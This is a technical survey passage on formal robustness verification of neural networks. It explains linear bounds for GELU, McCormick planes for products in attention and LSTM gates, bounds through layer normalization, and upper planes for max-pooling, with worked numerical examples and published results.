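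The system is not fully automatic for smooth functions and still needs some of the expert work it was meant to avoid. ProveSound could not handle GELU, ELU or the sigmoid because of the limits of Z3, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules and supplied the counterexamples by hand. A solver such as dReal can check smooth functions on a given interval, as LinSyn does, but a general rule must hold for all values of l and u.

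GPT-5's rule for GELU is sound but loose. Its lower line on every interval is x/2, the tangent at zero, and its upper line on intervals below zero is 0. On [−3, −0.5], the lower line falls to −1.5 at the left end, where GELU is −0.004. The two lines enclose an area of 2.19 on this interval, compared with about 0.10 for Shi and colleagues' hand-derived lines.

The caption for the rule also wrongly describes GELU as monotonic and takes the output limits from the two ends of the interval, which misses the minimum when it lies between them. If the code follows the caption, its output limits are unsound even though its bounding lines are sound.

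Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5's rules inside a verifier. The generated rules gave the same results as hand-written ones where those existed, as for ReLU and HardTanh. On MNIST, the GELU rule certified 94 per cent of correctly classified images for a network with three layers of 100 neurons, and all such images for a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. The ELU rule certified only 14 per cent on the smaller architecture. The allowed change per pixel was 0.005, about a sixth of the 8/255 used in SLiR's tests, so the high GELU scores do not show that the rule is competitive with SLiR's lines.

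## Products of two variables and gated units

A linear layer multiplies each value by a fixed weight, which a verifier can handle exactly. Many networks also multiply two values that both change with the input. A linear bound on such a product xy is a plane, ax + by + c, that must hold over a rectangle of possible pairs (x, y).

### Where networks multiply

A transformer's attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each position in the sequence, called its query, key and value. To score position j for position i, the layer multiplies each entry of i's query by the matching entry of j's key and adds the results. Softmax turns these scores into weights. The layer then multiplies each position's value by its weight, which gives a second set of products, and adds the weighted values.

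An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory c from one step to the next. At each step, it computes f, i, g and o as linear functions of the current input and the previous output. Then

c_new = σ(f)·c_old + σ(i)·tanh(g),
output = σ(o)·tanh(c_new).

Each sigmoid factor acts as a gate that blocks a value when the factor is near 0 and passes the value when the factor is near 1. Each memory cell needs three products per step.

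The gated feed-forward layers of Llama and Qwen compute SiLU(p)·q, where p and q are linear functions of the same vector. Softmax and normalization layers contain products too, because dividing by a number is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal.

### The four McCormick planes

Let x lie between x_l and x_u, and y between y_l and y_u. Then x − x_l and y − y_l are never negative, so neither is their product:

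(x − x_l)(y − y_l) ≥ 0.

Expanding this and moving xy to one side gives a lower plane. Three similar products give the other planes:

- (x − x_l)(y − y_l) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ y_l·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_l,
- (x_u − x)(y_u − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ y_u·x + x_u·y − x_u·y_u,
- (x − x_l)(y_u − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ y_u·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_u,
- (x_u − x)(y − y_l) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ y_l·x + x_u·y − x_u·y_l.

For x in [−1, 2] and y in [0, 3], the lower planes are −y and 3x + 2y − 6, and the upper planes are 3x − y + 3 and 2y. The table compares them with the product at the four corners and the centre.

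| (x, y) | xy | −y | 3x + 2y − 6 | 3x − y + 3 | 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | −3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 3 |

McCormick published these bounds in 1976, and Al-Khayyal and Falk proved in 1983 that they form the convex and concave envelopes of xy. The two lower planes cross along the diagonal from (−1, 3) to (2, 0), which cuts the rectangle into two triangles. On each triangle, the higher of the two planes equals xy at all three corners. A convex function that stays below xy can't rise above that plane anywhere in the triangle, so no convex lower bound is higher than the maximum of the two planes. The same argument with the other diagonal proves the upper side.

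### How large the gaps are

The gap between xy and a McCormick plane equals the product used to derive the plane. For the plane −y, the gap is (x + 1)y, which is zero along two sides of the rectangle and grows to 9 at the corner (2, 3). The largest gap for a single McCormick plane always equals the rectangle's area, which is 9 here.

With both lower planes, the gap at each point is the smaller of the two planes' gaps. Let s and t be the positions of x and y within their intervals, measured from 0 to 1. The two gaps are st and (1 − s)(1 − t) times the rectangle's area. The smaller of two nonnegative numbers is at most the square root of their product, and s(1 − s) and t(1 − t) are each at most 1/4, so the smaller gap is at most a quarter of the area. In the example, the largest gap is 2.25, at the centre.

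If halving the perturbation halves both intervals, the area and all the gaps fall to a quarter. The product is therefore almost linear over narrow intervals, but the bounds loosen quickly as the intervals widen.

### Why volume cannot choose the plane

Back-substitution keeps only one plane on each side, so the verifier must give up one of the two lower planes or combine them. The usual rule for a single neuron is to enclose the least area, which for a product becomes the least volume. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, looked for the planes that minimize this volume. They found two solutions on each side with equal volumes and adopted the first of each:

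lower: y_l·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_l,
upper: y_u·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_u.

In the example these are −y and 3x − y + 3. Both are exact along the left side of the rectangle, where x = −1, and they are furthest apart on the right side. If the factors were swapped, the program would choose 2y as the upper plane, so the choice partly depends on their order.

The two lower planes tie because the volume beneath a plane depends only on its height at the centre, as with the area beneath a line. Both planes have the same height there, −1.5, because they cross on a diagonal through the centre, and so does every mixture of the two. A sound lower plane can be at most −3 at (−1, 3) and 0 at (2, 0), so it can be at most −1.5 at the centre, which is midway between those points. Both planes and all their mixtures therefore leave the same minimum volume, 20.25, between themselves and the product. The exact lower envelope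 leaves a third of this, 6.75.

The planes can still give very different output bounds. The next table shows the lower bound that each plane gives for three expressions over the same rectangle. The third plane is the average of the first two.

| Lower plane | Volume | xy | xy − 3x | xy − 1.5x − 0.5y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −y | 20.25 | −3 | −9 | −7.5 |
| 3x + 2y − 6 | 20.25 | −9 | −6 | −7.5 |
| 1.5x + 0.5y − 3 | 20.25 | −4.5 | −6 | −3 |
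| True minimum | – | −3 | −6 | −3 |

The plane that Shi, Zhang and colleagues chose is exact for xy alone, but it misses the minimum of the last expression by 4.5. The mixture gives that minimum exactly because its slopes cancel the other two terms.

### The mixing parameter

GenBaB, the 2024 framework in which Shi and colleagues also introduced their GELU bounds, uses this freedom through the tuned mixtures already applied to SiLU. Its lower plane is α times the first McCormick plane plus 1 − α times the second:

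slope in x: α·y_l + (1 − α)·y_u,
slope in y: α·x_l + (1 − α)·x_u,
constant: −α·x_l·y_l − (1 − α)·x_u·y_u.

A second parameter mixes the upper planes. Any value from 0 to 1 is sound, because an average of two lower bounds is a lower bound. Setting α = 1 gives the fixed plane from 2020.

The optimizer needs only mixtures of the lower planes. Every mixture equals xy at the two corners where those planes cross. Its values at the other two corners have a fixed sum, and changing α raises one while lowering the other. A sound lower plane can't exceed xy at any corner, so some mixture matches or exceeds it at all four corners, and therefore everywhere on the rectangle.

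Tuning can therefore find the exact minimum of one product plus linear terms, as long as x and y vary independently over the rectangle. If the minimum of xy − ax − by is m, then ax + by + m is a sound lower plane for xy. Some mixture lies on or above this plane, so that mixture also gives the bound m.

This guarantee does not extend to a whole network, where several products can share a factor and the factors usually depend on one another. Shi and colleagues do not report an experiment that isolates the effect of α.

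### Products in a transformer

Shi, Zhang and colleagues' models split 256 hidden values among four attention heads. If the split is even, each score is a sum of 64 products. The verifier bounds each product by its plane, then replaces the query and key entries with their own linear bounds, using the usual sign rule.

Using only back-substitution takes a lot of computation here because every position's output depends on every other position. For a sequence of length n, the verifier would need coefficients for n² pairs of positions. Shi and colleagues therefore propagate linear bounds forward through each attention layer, expressing every value in terms of the perturbed words only, and use back-substitution between attention layers.

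They tested three versions on smaller models that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, perturbing the embedding of one word. Using back-substitution throughout certified an average radius of 0.947 and took 140 seconds. Propagating bounds forward throughout took 12 seconds, but the radius fell to 0.599. Combining the two methods certified a radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds.

On the full-sized models, they compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest word that would change the answer. All the models used a simplified normalization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

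| Layers | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest successful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

On average over ten Yelp reviews, linear bounds certify much larger radii than interval bounds. With one layer, the certified radius is 48 per cent of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction when substituted, but this falls to 7 per cent with three layers.

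Products probably contribute to this decline. In the first layer, only the changed word's query, key and value vary. Its score against any other word has one constant factor, so the planes are exact, and only its score against itself has two varying factors. From the second layer on, every position can vary, so both factors of every score can too. But the models also contain softmax and ReLU, so the figures do not show how much looseness comes from the products.

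### When the factors depend on each other

The simplest product with dependent factors is x times x. For x in [−1, 2], setting y = x in the McCormick planes reduces both upper planes to x + 2, which is the chord of x² and therefore the tightest linear upper bound.

The lower planes become −2x − 1 and 4x − 4, the tangents to x² at the two ends of the interval. They meet at x = 0.5, where both equal −2 and x² is 0.25. Every mixture of them passes through this point, so none can prove a lower bound above −2, which is also the bound from interval arithmetic. The true minimum is 0, and a verifier that treats x² as a single function can prove it with the tangent at x = 0.

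The upper planes lose no precision because they are exact at (−1, −1) and (2, 2), which are pairs of factors that can occur. The lower planes are loose because they are exact at (−1, 2) and (2, −1), where x would need to have two values at once. The lower bound on SiLU was loose for the same reason when the verifier multiplied x by its sigmoid.

If one factor falls as the other rises, the upper bound is looser than the lower bound. For p(1 − p) with p between 0 and 1, both lower planes equal 0, which is the exact chord. The best bound the upper planes give on the maximum is 0.5, twice the true maximum of 0.25.

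The two factors of a product in a network usually depend partly on each other. A word's query and key are computed from the same representation, the two halves of a gated feed-forward layer from the same vector, and all of an LSTM's gates from the same input. Back-substitution eventually writes both factors in terms of the shared inputs, as in −2x − 1, but by then the planes already allow for pairs of values that can't occur together.

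### Joint bounds for LSTM gates

The products in an LSTM have the form σ(x)y or σ(x)tanh(y). A verifier can bound the sigmoid and tanh with lines and the product with McCormick planes, or it can bound the whole expression directly with planes, as the earliest LSTM verifiers did.

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) describe what they believe is the first method to certify recurrent networks. Constant planes at the minimum and maximum of the expression would be sound bounds. To get tighter planes, they treat the two slopes and the intercept as unknowns in a constrained optimization problem, which they solve by gradient descent.

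This search runs separately for each product and again for each perturbation size the verifier tries. On a server with 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for those with 14 steps.

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, criticize this search for its cost and because it offers no guarantee of reaching the best plane. Their verifier, Prover, instead finds a lower plane in two steps:

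1. Sample 100 points in the rectangle and solve a linear program for the plane that lies on or below the function at those points with the smallest total gap.
2. Find the point in the whole rectangle where the plane rises furthest above the function, and lower the plane by that amount.

Unlike LinSyn, Prover needs no solver for the second step, because it has formulas. Let D be σ(x)y minus the plane Ax + By + C. For a fixed x, D is linear in y, so its minimum lies on the top or bottom edge of the rectangle. On such an edge, the minimum is either at a corner or where D stops changing with x. With s = σ(x), this happens when

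s(1 − s) = A/y,

which is a quadratic equation in s. For σ(x)tanh(y), the minimum can also lie inside the rectangle, and the candidates there are solutions of a fourth-degree equation in s:

s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − Bs − A² = 0.

The program evaluates D at all the candidates and corners and takes the smallest value. Ryou and colleagues prove that the plane approaches the minimum-volume plane as the number of samples grows.

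Prover computes five candidate planes for each of the lower and upper bounds. One uses samples from the whole rectangle, and the other four use samples from the triangles on either side of each diagonal. All five must hold on the whole rectangle. Gradient search then chooses how much of each to mix, which fits the resulting plane to the network's output. For a plain product xy, the two triangles on either side of the correct diagonal would give the two McCormick planes, so GenBaB's parameter is a simpler version of the same idea.

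### A worked gate

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method with a single LSTM step whose input x lies between −1.2 and 1.2. The aim is to prove that the second output is always larger than the first. The second output is σ(o)tanh(c), where o lies between 0.4 and 1.6. The five candidates for its lower bound reduce to two different planes:

0.04o + 0.46c + 0.01 and 0.13o + 0.63c − 0.17.

With the minimum-volume planes throughout, the lower bound on the difference between the outputs is −0.11, so the proof fails. The search gives the first plane a total weight of 0.31 and the second 0.69, and makes similar changes for the other products. This raises the bound to 0.01, so the proof succeeds. The true minimum difference is about 0.10, at x = 1.2.

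(The paper gives the range of c as −0.79 to 0.62, but the first plane would be unsound there. From the paper's own formulas, c actually lies between about 0.23 and 0.77, where both planes are sound.)

On this rectangle, bounding the gate in parts gives almost the same planes. Sigmoid and tanh are both concave over these ranges, so their chords are the best lower lines. Substituting the chords into the McCormick planes gives

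0.044o + 0.467c + 0.010 and 0.126o + 0.649c − 0.162.

The two approaches agree because each chord is exact at both ends of its interval. The combined planes therefore equal the function at the same three corners as the best joint planes.

Bounding the sigmoid and the product separately loses more tightness when the product needs a sigmoid line that is not exact at both ends of the interval. For σ(x)y with x in [0, 2] and y in [−1, 1], the highest sound lower plane at (0.5, 0) reaches −0.116, while the highest one built from parts reaches −0.122. The function is 0 there, so 0.116 of the gap comes from using a plane and only about 0.006 from building it in parts.

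### Joint and separate bounds in experiments

Shi and colleagues compared Prover with α,β-CROWN, which bounds LSTM gates in parts and tunes the mixtures. One network, which they chose as the hardest, came from Prover's experiments on handwritten digits. They trained the other two on small colour photographs and left out images that plain CROWN could already verify. The number of images on which an attack failed is the most that either method could verify.

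| LSTM | Ceiling | Prover | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | α,β-CROWN, with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 steps, 32 units | 98 | 63 | 82 | 84 |
| Photographs, 4 steps, 32 units | 100 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Photographs, 4 steps, 64 units | 100 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

Separate bounds certified more images on all three networks, even without splitting. The comparison is between two whole verifiers, so this doesn't mean that a gate is easier to bound in parts. α,β-CROWN can also tune the lines for each sigmoid and tanh, while Prover chooses only among mixtures of its five planes. Still, the results give little reason to derive special planes for LSTM gates, and they are consistent with LinSyn's near tie with auto_LiRPA on a standard LSTM.

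Tuning seems to matter more than using joint planes. In Ryou and colleagues' tests on recordings of spoken digits, tuned mixtures certified more inputs than single minimum-volume planes, although both versions used joint planes.

Neither approach accounts for the dependence between a gate's two inputs. In the worked gate, o and c both rise with x, so c is never near 0.77 when o is 0.4, but Prover's planes and the McCormick planes must still hold at that corner of the rectangle. To exclude such points, a verifier would have to bound the gate as a function of the inputs that o and c share.

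## Reciprocals, square roots and normalization layers

Bounding the parts of an LSTM gate separately loses little tightness. Normalization layers are a harder test of this approach because they chain several nonlinear steps that all depend on the same inputs.

The main argument for bounding in parts is that a verifier with rules for sums, products, powers, roots, exponentials and reciprocals can bound any formula built from them, including formulas its developers never considered. Xu and colleagues compare this to automatic differentiation, which freed researchers from deriving gradients by hand for each new network. They note that before their library, each extension of linear bounds to residual, graph, recurrent or transformer networks needed its own implementation.

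### Four rules with one shape

The exponential and the square are convex everywhere, the reciprocal is convex for positive inputs, and the square root is concave. A chord and a tangent can therefore bound each of them, as they do for the sigmoid on one side of zero. Shi and colleagues worked out these rules in 2020 for their transformer verifier, and they prefer the tangent at the midpoint.

| Function | Upper line | Lower line | Condition on the interval [l, u] or on the touching point d |
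|---|---|---|---|
| eˣ | Chord | Tangent at d | d < l + 1, if the lower line must stay positive |
| x² | Chord | Tangent at d | d ≤ 2l if l ≥ 0, d ≥ 2u if u ≤ 0, otherwise d = 0, if the lower line must not be negative |
| 1/x | Chord | Tangent at d | l > 0 |
| √x | Tangent at d | Chord | l ≥ 0 |

The conditions for 1/x and √x keep the functions defined. The other two protect the next step in a formula. In a normalization layer, squares feed a square root, so a lower line that dips below zero would give the root an invalid range. On [1, 4], for example, the midpoint tangent to x² is 5x − 6.25, which is −1.25 at x = 1. The tangent at d = 2 is 4x − 4, which is exactly zero there. (For l ≥ 0, Shi and colleagues print the larger of the midpoint and 2l as the touching point, but their own condition requires the smaller.)

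For 1/x on [0.5, 2], the chord joins (0.5, 2) to (2, 0.5), so the upper line is 2.5 − x. The tangent parallel to the chord touches the curve at x = 1 and gives the lower line 2 − x. The vertical gap between the two lines is 0.5. Using the tangent at the midpoint, 1.6 − 0.64x, as the lower line instead reduces the area between the lines from 0.75 to 0.675.

The midpoint tangent also has the advantage of staying positive on the whole interval. The parallel tangent, which touches the curve at √(lu), reaches zero at the right end when u = 4l, as in this example. When u > 4l, it falls below zero there, although the reciprocal of a positive number is always positive.

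The chord also becomes very loose near zero. Its largest gap from the curve is (1/√l − 1/√u)², which is 0.5 on [0.5, 2] but 4.7 on [0.1, 1].

With these rules, a verifier can bound x/y by bounding 1/y and then the product of x and 1/y. Shi and colleagues chose this route because a plane that bounds x/y directly is hard to check. For a fixed positive x the quotient is convex in y, so the plane can come closest to it partway along an edge of the rectangle, and checking the corners is not enough. (In their numerical example, the smallest gap is in fact at a corner.)

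### Batch normalization needs no relaxation

Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. During training, both come from the current batch. At inference, the network uses fixed values stored during training, so the layer multiplies each feature by one constant and adds another. A verifier can merge this operation exactly into a neighbouring linear layer.

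Xu and colleagues trained a convolutional network with batch normalization to be easy to certify. It classified 46 per cent of small colour photographs correctly, and they certified 33 per cent for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. None of the gap between these figures comes from relaxing the normalization layers.

### Layer normalization as a chain

Transformers usually normalize each position's features by their own mean and standard deviation. Both statistics change with the input, so the verifier can't treat them as constants. Layer normalization computes the normalized features z₁ to z_d from the features x₁ to x_d in seven steps. It then multiplies each z_k by a trained gain γ_k and adds a trained constant, which is a linear step.

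| Step | Formula | What the relaxation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | m = (x₁ + … + x_d)/d | Nothing |
| Difference | c_k = x_k − m | Nothing |
| Square | q_k = c_k² | Much of the lower bound when c_k can be zero |
| Average | v = (q₁ + … + q_d)/d | Nothing more |
| Square root | s = √(v + ε) | Little |
| Reciprocal | r = 1/s | Little |
| Product | z_k = c_k·r | The dependence between c_k and r |

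The constant ε is small, often 10⁻⁵, and prevents division by zero.

Bounding the square root and the reciprocal separately loses little precision because their linear bounds combine well. If we ignore ε and v ranges from 0.01 to 1, then s = √v ranges from 0.1 to 1. The chord of the root gives s ≥ 0.091 + 0.909v, and the chord of the reciprocal r = 1/s gives r ≤ 11 − 10s. Together they give r ≤ 10.09 − 9.09v, which is the chord of 1/√v. The tangents also combine into a tangent of 1/√v if the root's tangent touches at v₀ and the reciprocal's touches at √v₀.

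Squaring causes a more serious problem. For example, the four features t, 1 − t, −t and t − 1, with t between −0.1 and 1.1, have mean zero and variance (t² + (1 − t)²)/2, which is never below 0.25. But each feature is zero for some t in this range, so Shi and colleagues' rule gives every square the lower line 0, and the lower bound on the variance is also 0.

Taking the tangents at 1/2 for the first two features and at −1/2 for the others would solve this instead, because the terms in t cancel and the bound is exactly 0.25. However, these tangents violate the condition that each lower line is never negative. A verifier could drop the condition and replace any negative bound on the variance with zero, which is sound because an average of squares is never negative.

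RMS normalization, which Llama and Qwen use, divides each x_k by the square root of ε plus the average of the x_k². Unlike layer normalization, it doesn't compute the mean and subtract it. Those two steps are linear, so the verifier still has to bound the same nonlinear steps.

### How the chain fails when the variance can be small

Suppose there are four features, ε is zero, and the verifier has bounded each centred value c_k to [−1, 1] and the variance to [0.01, 1]. The standard deviation is then between 0.1 and 1, and its reciprocal between 1 and 10. Multiplying the intervals for c_k and the reciprocal gives output bounds of [−10, 10].

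No output can be that large. If c₁ = 1, the other three centred values must sum to −1, so their squares sum to at least 1/3, with equality when all three are −1/3. The variance is then at least (1 + 1/3)/4 = 1/3, so the output is at most √3, or about 1.73. No input gives both c₁ = 1 and a variance of 0.01.

| Centred value c₁ | Smallest possible variance | Largest true output | Largest output the intervals allow |
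|---|---|---|---|
| 0.173 | 0.010 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 1.73 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.73 | 10 |

Linear bounds help only slightly, because the McCormick planes for the product must still hold at the impossible corner. Tuning every line and plane for this one output and using the fact that the centred values sum to zero would lower the upper bound only to about 8.3.

### The general limit

The same argument works for any number of features. With ε = 0, the normalized values sum to zero and their squares sum to d. If one of them is z_k, the other d − 1 sum to −z_k. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, and this minimum is z_k²/(d − 1). So

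d ≥ z_k² + z_k²/(d − 1) = z_k²·d/(d − 1),

and therefore |z_k| ≤ √(d − 1).

With a positive ε, the squares sum to d·v/(v + ε), which is less than d, so the limit still holds. For RMS normalization the values need not sum to zero, and the limit is √d.

In the chain, ε also guarantees that the reciprocal is at most 1/√ε, which keeps the bounds finite even if the verifier cannot rule out a variance of zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵, however, that maximum is 316. If the variance in the four-feature example could be zero, the chain would allow outputs of up to 316, although the true limit would still be √3. A larger ε would tighten the chain's bounds, but it would also change the function the network computes.

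### Removing the division

Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization, which makes the layer linear. They compared this simplified layer, which the Yelp models described above already used, with standard layer normalization and with no normalization. They also tested models that classify sentences from film reviews (SST).

The certified radii rose sharply. On the one-layer Yelp model, for example, the average went from 0.019 to 0.483. These numbers are hard to compare directly because the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer was 14 to 25 times larger in the models with standard normalization. The table therefore gives the radius as a percentage of that distance.

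| Model | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: no division | Accuracy: no normalization | Radius: standard | Radius: no division | Radius: no normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 0.13% | 48% | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 0.016% | 14% | 15% |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 0.082% | 69% | 71% |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 0.017% | 50% | 50% |

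Removing the division improved the percentage by a factor of several hundred or more and lowered accuracy by at most half a point. Shi and colleagues conclude that the change appears worthwhile. But the models with no normalization at all were about as accurate, so these tasks hardly needed normalization. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much the change would harm a large language model, where normalization helps to keep training stable.

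The later paper *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* also leaves out the variance in its standard transformers, which have up to six layers. Its six-layer models are at most half a percentage point more accurate than its one-layer models, so they are not a demanding test either.

The main drawback is that the certificate applies only to the modified network. To verify an existing model with standard normalization, one would have to retrain it without the division and use the retrained model instead.

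### Using what is always true of the output

A verifier can instead keep the standard layer and add the limit √(d − 1) as an extra fact. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of attention heads. It aims to prove, for example, that a head still gives the most weight to the same word when the input changes slightly.

Zhang and colleagues describe a layer's possible values by polynomials in shared unknowns between −1 and 1, together with equations that the unknowns must satisfy. This form represents products exactly, but layer normalization still needs a relaxation. After relaxing it, they cut each feature's range to the part the limit allows. In the four-feature example, this would reduce [−10, 10] to [−1.73, 1.73].

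The range of each normalized feature can therefore never be wider than 2|γ_k|√(d − 1), however large the perturbation is and however many layers come before. This stops errors from growing without limit at these points, but ranges inside the attention and feed-forward parts can still grow. (The paper states that the squares sum to exactly d while using ε = 10⁻⁵. They sum to slightly less, which doesn't affect the limit.)

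The limit is also very loose in wide networks. GPT-2 small, one of the models they tested, has 768 features per position, so the limit is 27.7, while the average square of the normalized features is about 1. If a small perturbation moves a feature only between 0.9 and 1.1, the limit adds no information. Applying it to each feature separately also loses information, because only one feature at a time can reach the limit. With four features, the separate limits allow the squares to sum to 12, although the true maximum is 4.

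In GPT-2 small's first layer, Zhang and colleagues certified that the most-attended word stayed the same in 70.2 per cent of cases, compared with 43.5 per cent for CROWN. Sampling and attacks found no change in 72.7 per cent of cases, so no sound method could certify more than that. In the second layer, Zhang and colleagues certified 47.9 per cent and CROWN 0.2 per cent.

These results do not isolate the effect of the normalization limit, because the method also handles products exactly. The second-layer figure also depends on an error term that they estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests of their certificates, but a sampled estimate does not prove that the certificates hold. They also give a formula for a guaranteed but looser error term.

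### Bounding the layer as one function

A joint bound would treat z_k as a single function of the features. Part of this is easy to derive. Let Q be the sum of the squares of the other centred values. Then

z_k = c_k / √((c_k² + Q)/d + ε).

For any fixed positive Q, this is an S-shaped function of c_k with its inflection point at zero, so the rules for the sigmoid apply. The formula also keeps the dependence between numerator and denominator that the product step loses, because c_k now appears in both. The constraint Q ≥ 0 alone ensures that z_k cannot exceed √d, which lowers the bound in the four-feature example from 10 to 2. Adding the constraint Q ≥ c_k²/(d − 1) lowers it to √3. RMS normalization has the same form, with x_k in place of c_k, but this second constraint does not apply.

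However, a line in c_k alone must hold for every possible Q, so it ignores how the output changes with the other features. Back-substitution could then no longer cancel those changes against other terms the way it did for sigmoid(x) − 0.2x. To account for these changes, the verifier would need a plane in all d features and a proof that the plane is sound over a d-dimensional box. Splitting the box, as dReal does, is impractical because halving each side of a 768-dimensional box gives 2⁷⁶⁸ pieces.

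## Max-pooling

A max-pooling layer divides an image-like array of values into small windows, often two by two, and keeps only the largest value in each. Like normalization, it takes several inputs at once. Proving that a plane is sound over a box with many dimensions was the obstacle to bounding a normalization layer as one function, but the proof for max-pooling is short.

If one input's lower limit is at least as high as the upper limits of all the others, that input is always the largest, so the verifier can replace the maximum with it without any relaxation. More generally, the verifier can ignore any input whose upper limit is below another input's lower limit, because such an input is never the largest.

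### Lower planes

The maximum is never less than any of its inputs, so any single input is a sound lower bound, and so is any weighted average of the inputs. By the minimax theorem, for every sound lower plane there is a weighted average of the inputs that is at least as high everywhere in the box, so there is no need to consider other planes.

Verifiers differ in which input they use as the lower bound. DeepPoly uses the one with the largest lower limit, which gives the best guaranteed minimum. Two later methods, Ti-Lin and MaxLin, use the one with the largest midpoint, which encloses the least volume. As with products, the volume depends only on a plane's height at the centre of the box, and no lower plane can be higher there than the maximum, which is the largest midpoint. If x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 5], DeepPoly chooses x₁ and the other two choose x₂.

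### The corner test for upper planes

The maximum is a convex function, and subtracting a plane from it leaves it convex. A convex function on a box takes its largest value at a corner, so an upper plane is sound over the whole box exactly when it is sound at the corners.

Take x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], with three candidate upper bounds. The last row is the centre of the box.

| (x₁, x₂) | Maximum | 0.5x₁ + x₂ | 0.5x₂ + 1.5 | 3 |
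|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 3) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

All three upper bounds are sound. Each sloping plane is exact at three corners and 1 too high at the fourth, and the volume between it and the maximum is 1.83. For the constant, that volume is 3.83, and the constant is nowhere tighter than 0.5x₂ + 1.5.

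The two sloping planes cross along a diagonal, and taking the lower of the two at each point gives the exact concave envelope, as with the McCormick planes. Comparing volumes again gives no reason to prefer either plane, but the better choice depends on the expression being bounded. For an upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) − 0.5x₂, the plane 0.5x₂ + 1.5 gives the exact maximum, 1.5, while 0.5x₁ + x₂ gives 2.5. For max(x₁, x₂) − 0.5x₁ − x₂, the second plane gives the exact maximum, 0, while the first gives 1.

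The test doesn't work for lower planes. The plane 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 is at or below the maximum at all four corners, but at (1, 1) it equals 1.5, which is above the maximum of 1.

### Five rules and one formula

A two-by-two window has 16 corners and a three-by-three window has 512, so a general formula is more convenient than a check. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, write several earlier rules in one notation. Their verifier is called CNN-Abs. Let λ be a threshold no lower than the largest lower limit. The upper plane is

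λ + the sum of (uᵢ − λ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) over all inputs with uᵢ > λ.

To see that the plane is sound, suppose x_M is the largest input. If u_M ≤ λ, the plane is at least λ, which is at least x_M. Otherwise, λ plus the term for x_M is a line that rises from λ at x_M = l_M to u_M at x_M = u_M. This line is at or above x_M at both ends, and therefore in between, and the other terms are nonnegative.

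Ostrovsky and colleagues prove this for a narrower range of λ, but the argument covers every λ at or above the largest lower limit. Four published rules differ only in their choice of λ. The example is a window with inputs in [0, 4], [0, 3], [0, 2] and [0, 1].

| Rule | Threshold λ | Plane in the example | Lowest | At the centre | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | See below | 1 + 0.75x₁ + 0.67x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 1 | 4 | 7 |
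| Ti-Lin | Third-largest upper limit | 2 + 0.5x₁ + 0.33x₂ | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| MaxLin | Second-largest upper limit | 3 + 0.25x₁ | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| DeepPoly | Largest upper limit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

CNN-Cert, a 2019 verifier for convolutional networks, starts with the λ that makes the plane's slopes add up to 1. If that λ is outside the range from the largest lower limit to the smallest upper limit above that lower limit, CNN-Cert moves it to the nearer end. In this example, λ moves from 1.44 to 1. Ti-Lin uses the greater of the largest lower limit and the third-largest upper limit.

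The fifth rule, CNN-Abs, keeps three planes and passes them all to a linear programming solver. Their thresholds are the largest lower limit, the smallest upper limit above it, and the second-largest upper limit. MaxLin later used only the third plane.

### Testing the claims of optimality

Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, introduced Ti-Lin and correctly claimed that its plane encloses the least volume of any single upper plane. Let x₁ and x₂ be the inputs with the two largest upper limits, u₁ and u₂. Take two opposite corners of the box, one with x₁ at its upper limit and x₂ at its lower limit, the other with these reversed. The maximum is at least u₁ at the first corner and at least u₂ at the second. The centre is halfway between the corners, so every sound upper plane must be at least (u₁ + u₂)/2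 there. In the example, this bound is 3.5, and Ti-Lin's plane equals 3.5 at the centre.

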